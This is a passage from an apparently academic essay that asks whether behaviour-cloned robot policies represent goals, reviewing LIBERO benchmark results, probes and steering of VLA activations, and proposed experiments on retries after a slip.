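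The proposed explanation is based on watching the robot, and the averages complicate it. If every box had started with the same number of objects and the policy had stopped when a fixed number remained, it would have moved about the same number regardless of the request. But it moved more on average when the request was larger, so either the boxes started fuller in those trials or the instruction had some effect.

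If the explanation is right, one could argue that the robot does have a goal, which is a box with the usual number of objects left in it. It works until the box reaches that condition, then stops. Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably call this a purpose, and under Flint's definition the usual remainder is a target configuration, although it is not the outcome the person requested.

Under the representational definition, it matters whether the familiar scene helps select the actions that lead to it or only ends them. A policy might map any fuller box to "pick another" and the familiar one to "go home", without representing the familiar box while picking. Such a policy would resemble the hand on the track that always settled at 10. A sharper test would be to start the robot with fewer objects in the box than in the familiar scene. If it put some back, the familiar scene would be controlling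 both removal and replacement, and the robot could not have copied the replacement movement from a demonstration. If it went home or froze, it might just lack the skill, since its demonstrators only took objects out.

The version with memory stopped at the right number in 66 of 80 trials. This result shows that the same kind of training can make a robot's stopping point depend on the request and on what it has already done. But the demonstrators had stopped after one, two, three or four objects on request, so the policy could have copied that rule. A request for five objects, which the demonstrations didn't include, would have been a better test.

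### Narrow training and policies that do better

A defender of the goal-representation account can object that LIBERO practically trains policies to ignore the target. Each grocery item stood in one place in its demonstrations, so "go to the milk" and "go to where the milk was" fit the recordings equally well, as with the clone on the track whose target never moved. Failures after such training show that the loss permits a policy to ignore the target, but they may be weak evidence about policies trained on more varied scenes.

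The evidence partly supports this objection. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 received the same LIBERO demonstrations, but they already differed in their attention to moved objects before that training began. The difference must therefore come from earlier stages, although Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the factor that preserved the ability in π0.5.

Some policies come much closer to passing. Zhang and colleagues tested RSS, a method that requires additional training and strengthens the instruction's influence. Its gripper first closed on the moved grocery item in 78.8% of trials, and it completed the task in 54.8%. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 0.2% of the moved items, although it and RSS have almost the same success rate on the original LIBERO tasks (96.8% and 96.6%). RSS still reached fewer than half of the targets that had moved by more than 30 centimetres. APT, another method with extra training,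 scored only 12.4% on moved groceries, so additional training does not reliably solve the problem.

The kind of change matters too. *LIBERO-Plus* varies object layouts, camera positions, lighting and several other conditions. Under its layout changes, all six policies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison first closed on the target in at least 87% of trials. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which disturbs the camera images during a run, reports that world-action models, which also predict how a scene will change, have different strengths and weaknesses from VLAs, so results from six VLAs should not be assumed to hold for every cloned policy.

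Even a perfect score on moved targets would not show that a policy represents its goal. A policy with varied training could learn to go to whichever visible object matches the name, which would still be state feedback with a better choice of object. RSS has passed much of a test that most of the others fail, but this does not show that it represents the item being in the basket.

### Swapping the object after a slip

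These experiments mostly concern the first attempt rather than retries, but a few of the published figures suggest later corrections. OpenVLA-OFT completed 3 of 500 trials with moved groceries, although its first close was on the target in only one. At distances of 20 to 30 centimetres, π0.5 completed 23 of 40 trials, although its first close was on the target in only 22. Unless the program misidentified the object in some closes, at least three of these successes came after the gripper had first closed on something else. Recordings of those trials would show whether the arm released the wrong object and went to the right one.

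A direct test would change the target between the slip and the retry. The experimenters would train a policy on demonstrations in which a cup and a tin of similar size both appear all over the table, so that neither object has a usual place. During a test run, they would let the gripper close on the cup and then force it open for a moment, much as Liufu and colleagues did. Before the policy received its next image, they would make one of these changes:

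1. They leave the cup where it fell.
2. They put the tin where the cup fell and stand the cup elsewhere in view.
3. They remove the cup.
4. They remove an unrelated object and leave the cup.
5. They place the cup on the shelf, where the instruction says it should go.
6. They leave the scene alone and change the instruction from the cup to the tin.

The experimenters would record the next time the gripper closes based on a prediction made after the change. For comparison, they would start new runs from the same scenes with the arm in the same pose. A policy without memory should behave the same way in both cases, apart from chance. If a policy with memory behaves differently, the failed attempt has affected it.

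If the gripper closes on the tin in the second condition, the retry does not depend on which object it retrieves. If it goes to the cup instead, the retry is not simply repeating the grasp at the same spot, but state feedback could still explain it. Zhang and colleagues' distances suggest testing the cup at both 10 and 35 centimetres, since many policies may follow it to the nearer place and miss it at the farther one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that intervenes while a policy is running, finds weaknesses in adaptation and recovery that are not apparent from strong scores on ordinary tests. The same kind of intervention could be used to make the swap.

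If the cup is already on the shelf and the policy's observations include the shelf, another grasp at the table would resemble the goose continuing to pull after its egg is gone. Removing an unrelated object is the control for removing the cup.

Changing the instruction from the cup to the tin takes the place of devaluation. The cup still lies where an ordinary retry would pick it up, but it is no longer the requested object. If the arm picks up the cup anyway, the scene controlled the retry. If the arm turns to the tin, the instruction still controls the second attempt, and the experimenters would then need to find out whether the instruction specifies an outcome or only selects a familiar way of reaching for tins.

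## Whether policies encode success and the target, and act on them

If a robot arm turns from the cup to the tin when the instruction changes, its policy must carry some information about the new instruction. Researchers have begun to look for such information in the activations of cloned policies, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They have been able to decode which object was requested, how far the task has progressed and even whether it will eventually succeed. What these findings imply about goals depends on which of three claims the evidence supports: that the information can be decoded, that it influences the action, or that it works as a goal.

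The hand on the track shows how these claims differ. Suppose the clone receives the target's position $o$ but has learned the rule $5-0.5x$, which doesn't use it. Its early layers may still carry a copy of $o$. A linear probe, which is a linear model fitted to the activations, would then recover the target's position perfectly, even though the hand would still stop at 10. In a clone with the rule $0.5(o-x)$, overwriting the copy's value of 10 with 14 sends the hand to 14, so the copy does influence the action. But the copy only encodes the target's position and doesn't specify an outcome.

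### Reading success from a frozen network

The cloning loss has no term for success, so a record of success in the network would be a by-product of learning to imitate. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for one without changing any policy's parameters. They collected 1,400 successful and failed runs on LIBERO-Goal, one of the simulated LIBERO suites, and gave each moment $t$ of a successful run with $T$ steps the value

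$$v_t = \gamma^{T-1-t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

The target value is 0 at every moment of a failed run. In a successful run of 150 steps, it starts at 0.22, reaches 0.61 with 50 steps to go, and ends at 1. It therefore reflects both whether the run will succeed and how soon.

They then trained linear probes to predict this value from the activations of several networks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in this value that each network's best probe accounts for. Always guessing the average would score 0.

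| Source of the activations | New runs of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

π0.5's score of 0.74 looks impressive beside the 0.03 for elapsed time. But DINOv2, a general image network that never trained on robot control, reaches 0.69, and a random projection, whose weights come from no training at all, reaches 0.56. Most of what the probe reads from π0.5 is therefore available to anyone who looks at the scene. π0.5's best score also came from its vision encoder, the part that processes the camera images. The 0.05 advantage over DINOv2 may reflect robot training, but it is small.

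π0 is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that competent action requires such a record. In the LIBERO-PRO tests it completed almost all ordinary grocery tasks, yet its activations here predict success barely better than the joint readings do. Those were different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0's activations may have specialised in generating movement and lost the information about outcomes.

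A probe could score well just by detecting which task the robot is doing or how long it has been running. To rule this out, they compared pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step, with values at least 0.2 apart, and checked whether the probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher value. Their main probe on π0.5 ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and ten probes from two layers averaged 92.2%. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%.

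The matching controls for elapsed time and task, but not for the visible state of the scene. If two successful runs are at step 60, one 20 steps from finishing and the other 80, their values are 0.82 and 0.45. The plate in the first run may already be touching its destination. A probe that measured the distance between plate and destination would rank the two runs correctly without any information about whether they will succeed. Repeating the comparison with DINOv2's activations would show how much of the 92% comes from appearance alone.

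An estimate of success should also depend on the outcome the instruction asks for. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the instruction while keeping the image. With one probe, the original instruction scored higher in only 53.7% of pairs. On average it scored 0.12 higher with this probe, but 0.08 and 0.02 lower with two others. So the probes mostly measure how far a familiar manipulation has advanced, regardless of the instruction. They also transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks. On another benchmark, π0.5 probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on new runs of familiar tasks but −0.85 on unfamiliar ones, far worse than predicting the average.

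### Choosing among sampled movements

Zhang and colleagues next used the probe to choose the robot's movements. At each decision, π0.5 generated 16 possible action chunks. For each one, the program ran the first five actions in the simulator, recorded the reward and whether the task was complete, applied the probe to the resulting scene, and reset the simulator. If any candidates had completed the task, the program chose the one with the highest probe score among them. Otherwise, it put the reward and probe score on a common scale, added them, and chose the candidate with the highest total. It then carried out that candidate's first five actions in the actual episode.

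| Task | Policy's usual output | Random choice of 16 | Choice by probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the bottle on the wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Each figure comes from 300 runs. In the headline result, success at pushing the plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, but choosing at random accounts for 7 of those 17.6 points. Some of those 7 points may come from timing, since the policy normally executes a whole chunk of actions, while the other two methods execute only five at a time and so respond to more recent images. The gain over random choice was 10.7 points for the plate and 8 for the wine rack, and neither is likely to be due to chance. In a third task, opening a drawer, the gain was 2 points. Pooled over all three tasks in the main balanced run, the advantage over random choice fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical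 significance.

The simulator also contributed to these gains, because it simulated the consequences of every candidate before the robot committed to one and checked directly for success. None of the three methods in the table uses the simulator's success check and reward without the probe, so the comparison can't show how much the probe added. If the reward stays at zero until the task is complete, the probe alone ranks the candidates at most decisions and accounts for more of the gains.

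The experiment shows at most that a program can use information from π0.5's activations to improve on π0.5. The policy's own choice never depended on the probe score. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that the policy's decoding does not fully exploit the signal. This is slight evidence against the goal-representation account of retries, since a signal the policy doesn't use cannot explain what the policy does.

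### Progress, failure and forecasts

Comparing π0.5 with PaliGemma, the image-and-text network it grew out of, gives a better idea of what robot training adds. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to both networks to predict the fraction of a task still to be done, using only successful demonstrations. On successful runs of six simulated tasks, the probe on π0.5 reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 and the one on PaliGemma 0.69. The paper suggests that learning to predict actions produced the difference. Familiarity with the simulator may also have contributed, because π0.5 had trained on 5,000 demonstrations from it. Robometer, a video-based progress model, improved from 0.63 to 0.76 when the researchers fine-tuned it on runs of these tasks.

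They use the probe to raise an alarm when a robot falls behind schedule. If $\hat\zeta$ is the estimated fraction remaining and successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the alarm score at step $t$ is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of successful runs, this monitor caught 64% of failed runs by the end. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) instead trains a classifier on the activations from successful and failed runs. In the same simulation, it was slightly better at distinguishing successful from failed runs when judging whole runs.

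An alarm of this kind need not mean that the activations encode a failure. Suppose successful runs last 200 steps, and the arm misses a grasp halfway through and freezes. The probe's reading stays at 0.5. By step 160 the scheduled value has fallen to 0.2, so the score, which is the difference between the two, reaches 0.3 and triggers the alarm. The evidence of failure comes from the program's clock, which a policy without memory does not have.

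Some activations also carry information about the near future. In *AdaPolicy*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained policies to produce an internal state along with each action chunk, from which a second network had to predict the next chunk. They report that the future positions of objects became easier to decode, although the training used no future images. A forecast that the cup will soon be on the shelf is closer to a represented outcome than an estimate of progress is. But the forecast may follow from the movement the policy is about to make, whereas a represented goal would have to determine that movement.

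### The instruction changes and the arm goes to the old target

For the requested object, researchers can compare what the network encodes with where the arm goes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed one word of the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket." The newly requested object was always in view and within reach, and in simulation it also appeared in the training data. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

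| Setting | Policy | Approached the requested object | Completed the requested task | Approached the old target | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
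| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Lack of skill can't explain this pattern, because the arms usually picked up the old target and delivered it to the basket. An observer who didn't know the new instruction would count those runs as successes. An unfamiliar scene, which complicates tests that move or remove objects, doesn't explain the pattern either, because the scene was exactly the one from training.

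The result for π0.5 doesn't fit easily with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, where a changed request usually sent the gripper to where the newly requested object used to be. The two findings are compatible if the old target in Jiang and colleagues' scenes was often where demonstrators used to pick up the requested object. Otherwise, the difference may come from the trained versions of π0.5 or from the scoring, since one study recorded the gripper's first closing and the other recorded a committed approach.

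The words did affect the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object, the grocery suite, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The other three policies also dropped to between 4% and 12% on LIBERO-Goal. The training data can explain the difference between the suites. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't reveal which task to do, and a policy that picked one at random would succeed about 10% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, each scene came with a single request. Each model had been fine-tuned on all the LIBERO suites together, so the same network relied on the words when the demonstrations required them and mostly followed the scene otherwise.

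To test whether the networks' activations still contained the new request, the experimenters trained linear probes to identify the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T. They used 60 combinations of scene and request from the simulator and 36 from the physical robot. On held-out examples, the probes were essentially perfect in both models, before and after fine-tuning. Probes also identified the scene with near-perfect accuracy.

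Perfect decoding is not very surprising here, because the probes take as input the activations for the words of the instruction, which include "milk". The same sentence about milk appears with several scenes, so a probe can succeed by matching a sentence from its training data. The result does show that fine-tuning didn't erase the word. Researchers would need to decode the request from the activations for the actions to show that it reached the part of the network that produces the movement.

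A further measurement comes closer to testing whether policies act on the target. It applied each policy's own output layer to its intermediate activations, to see what movement the network would produce if it stopped there, and compared the results under different instructions. Naming another visible object changed these provisional movements more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. The comparison uses one successful run per model and measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the movements turned towards the named object.

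### Two attempts to explain the gap

One possible explanation is that the instruction contributes too little to the action. Jiang and colleagues added up how much each kind of input contributes, through the network's attention, to the activations that generate the movement. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. In GR00T, it ranged from about 12% to 23%. Images or joint readings contributed more.

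These shares poorly predict how much a policy's success depends on the instruction. π0.5's share varied by only about two percentage points across LIBERO, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence eliminated a third of its successes on the grocery tasks and almost nine-tenths on LIBERO-Goal. On RoboTwin, where the instruction contributed less than 2%, a random sentence still lowered success from 72.8% to 48.9%. A single word can determine which of two movements the policy makes, even if it adds little to the total.

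Another possible explanation is that the word for the new target doesn't direct the network's attention to the right object. In the example Jiang and colleagues show, the request changes from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the target's name stays on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picks up. This example may be unrepresentative, since barbecue sauce was also the exception to π0.5's generally accurate attention in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

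Jiang and colleagues also split the activations for the instruction into 12 components, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the requested object could. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object, in every layer analysed from the second onwards. One would expect this after training on scenes that each came with a single request. Jiang and colleagues stress that none of their internal measurements establishes a cause. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* remains better evidence of how an instruction stops controlling the arm, because blocking routes in the network changed where the arm went.

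### Pushing the activations

Steering experiments change the network more directly, by adding something to its activations while it runs. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA-OFT on a task with two mugs and two plates. They first trained a probe to predict, from the activations and a possible action chunk, how far the chunk would move each mug. In new runs, its predictions had an $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.98. A simpler probe, which assumed that a chunk has the same effect in every situation, reached 0.80 to 0.95. So the activations contain much of the information needed to predict what a movement will do, even though the policy was trained only to imitate.

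To raise a mug, for example, one might push the activations $z$ in the direction from which a probe reads the mug's height. This worked badly. Jeong and colleagues got much better results by also taking account of how the policy turns activations into movements:

$$z_\alpha = z + \alpha\,D^\top\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ describes how the quantity responds to changes in the movement, $D$ describes how the movement responds to changes in the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With this formula, the white mug's height typically differed by 12.9 millimetres between a strong push up and a strong push down, compared with 2.1 millimetres with the action-dependent probe direction alone. A direction from which one can read a quantity evidently does not always control it. Pushing along a direction from which the current distance between mug and plate can be read, in order to bring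 the white mug closer, moved it 11.3 millimetres farther away, whereas the formula brought it 11.9 millimetres closer.

They then applied the push at every new prediction for 2.4 seconds. Without the push, the gripper ended 11.8 centimetres from the white mug. Pushing towards the mug reduced this to 9 centimetres, and pushing away increased it to 20. When they pushed towards the yellow-and-white mug instead, the gripper ended about 3 centimetres closer to that mug. In every case the arm kept heading for the white mug, the first object in its task.

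This resembles the stimulated motor cortex in the paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, where the muscles act but the purpose stays the same. But it is weak evidence that OpenVLA-OFT has no changeable target, because Jeong and colleagues intervened in the last layer, just before the network converts its activations into commands. Earlier layers may already have determined the choice between mugs.

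Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report larger changes in behaviour in *RoboIRS*. They ran π0.5 on 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with altered backgrounds or rearranged objects and recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each. For each task, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the activations of failed and successful runs. They then added a classifier's direction to the activations of one predicted action in every layer, at 3% to 20% of the activations' size. Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, over 150 runs per task. Adding a single random direction instead gave 44.0%, so simply disturbing the network did not help.

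The steered activations clearly influence the action, but they don't behave like an estimate of success that the policy tries to raise. Lei and colleagues' classifier direction points towards failure, and they chose by trial whether to add or subtract it. In six of the 15 tasks, the reported result comes from adding it, which pushes the activations towards the side the classifier associates with failure. Two of these tasks improved from below 20% to around 70%. The labels may help explain this, because moments in a failed run counted as failure only from the point where the gripper left the region that successful runs had passed through. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise unusual positions.

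One task comes close to a change of target. After the objects had swapped places, π0.5 often picked up butter when the instruction asked for alphabet soup. With steering, it usually chose the soup, and success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. If the added direction encoded "soup", it should also help with the same request in a different scene. Lei and colleagues tried it in a scene with a changed background, where the policy tended to confuse the soup with salad dressing, and success was lower with steering (46%) than without it (about 59%). The direction may have encoded something like "a little further to the left", which would move the gripper from the butter to the soup in one scene and past the soup in the other. Once the gripper was near an object, ordinary state feedback could complete the grasp.

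### Supplying the estimate from outside

A separate component can improve a policy's behaviour by acting on information the policy leaves unused. Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *To Err is Robotic*, where they add Bellman-Guided Retrials to a diffusion policy. They note that policies trained on varied data may retry without being programmed to, but in an undirected way, and may not abandon a poor approach in time.

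Their addition is a value function, a network that estimates how many steps an expert would still need. It learns from the same demonstrations as the policy, on the assumption that the last image of each one shows success. The estimate $V$ is negative, so −40 means that 40 steps remain. Every $k$ steps of good progress should raise it by $k$, and the program intervenes when

$$V(s_{t-k}) > V(s_t) - k$$

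Suppose the estimate was −40 ten steps ago. If all has gone well, it is now −30, so the two sides are equal and the robot continues. If the gripper has missed and the estimate is still −38, the right-hand side is −48, and the program stops the attempt. It withdraws the arm, stores the position where the trouble arose, and has the policy generate several new action sequences. It then chooses the sequence with the greatest minimum distance from the stored positions.

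Du and colleagues report that success rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 50 on physical robots. Avoiding earlier failures can matter in one of their simulated tasks, where the robot has to lift a shower caddy and an invisible obstacle blocks some of the possible grips. The camera images don't show which grips will fail, so a policy without memory can keep choosing a blocked one.

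The original policy may already have had information about its progress. The value function learned from the policy's training data and assesses the same situations, and the probes described above found similar information in policies that made little use of it. The improvement shows that the original policy acted poorly on whatever estimate it had. The list of failed positions, by contrast, is new information. *FAR* (2026) addresses the same repeated mistakes, and *CCDP* (2025) also steers a policy away from actions that have failed.

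With the value function attached, the robot's retries depend on an internal estimate of the outcome. If an engineer overwrote the estimate so that it stopped rising even while the gripper held the caddy firmly, the program would withdraw the arm and start again. But the estimate only affects whether the robot retries and doesn't specify what the retry should achieve, so changing it could never make the robot put the caddy somewhere else.

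### Altering the signal at the moment of a slip

None of these studies changes an internal signal just after a policy drops something. Steering a whole run shows that activations affect success, but the retry might depend on different activations. To test this, researchers could take a cloned policy that reliably grasps again after a slip, find a signal that distinguishes a held cup from a dropped one, alter it, and see whether the policy still retries.

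A probe for the signal could reach perfect accuracy by using only the gripper's width. To prevent this, the gripper would hold the cup in half of the recordings, and in the other half it would hold the foam block suggested earlier while the cup stood on the table. The experimenters would train the probe on some cups and positions and test it on others. They would also train a second probe on DINOv2's activations to measure how much of the signal can be read from the image.

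In the next step, the experimenter lets the cup slip. When the policy makes its first prediction from an image taken after the slip, the experimenter replaces the signal with its value from a run in which the gripper still held the cup, but leaves the image unchanged. The reverse change, setting the signal to "cup lost" during a firm grasp, would be even more informative.

| What the experimenters do | If the signal controls the retry | If the retry depends on other information |
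|---|---|---|
| After a slip, set the signal to "cup held" | The arm lifts the empty gripper | The arm grasps again |
| During a firm grasp, set the signal to "cup lost" | The arm lets go of the cup and reaches for it again | The arm lifts the cup |
| After a slip, make a random change of the same size | The arm grasps again | The arm grasps again |

An alteration that damages the network's processing in general might stop an arm from retrying, but it is much less likely to make the arm release a cup and begin an orderly new approach. The alteration should be made before the final layer, since Jeong and colleagues' changes at the end of the network only bent the arm's path.

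If altering the signal doesn't change the retry, the signal might still matter. Information about a slip may reach the action through the wrist camera, the main camera and the joint readings, so altering one copy may have as little effect as blocking one of π0.5's two routes did in a familiar scene. The experimenters would need to alter the signal in several places at once or block the other routes.

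A positive result would show that the policy retries because an internal state registers that the cup is lost. Rule 2 from the earlier table of grippers, which lifts only if the cup is in the gripper, has such a state but no goal, and a copied correction could depend on such a state too. To test for a goal, the experimenters would have to combine the slip with the shelf-to-sink test by altering the destination signal and then knocking the cup out of the gripper on the way. If the arm retrieves the cup and continues to the sink, the altered signal has controlled both the original movement and the recovery.

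Two candidate signals already exist, the energy in Davies and colleagues' policy and Lei and colleagues' soup direction. Nobody has altered the energy separately to see whether the second attempt at the hook disappears. The soup direction would be even simpler to test. With the steering switched on, an experimenter could wait until the gripper holds the soup, force the gripper open, and move the can to the far side of the butter before the policy receives its next image. The arm should follow the can past the butter if the direction stands for the soup, but go back towards the can's old position if the direction only shifts the arm to one side.
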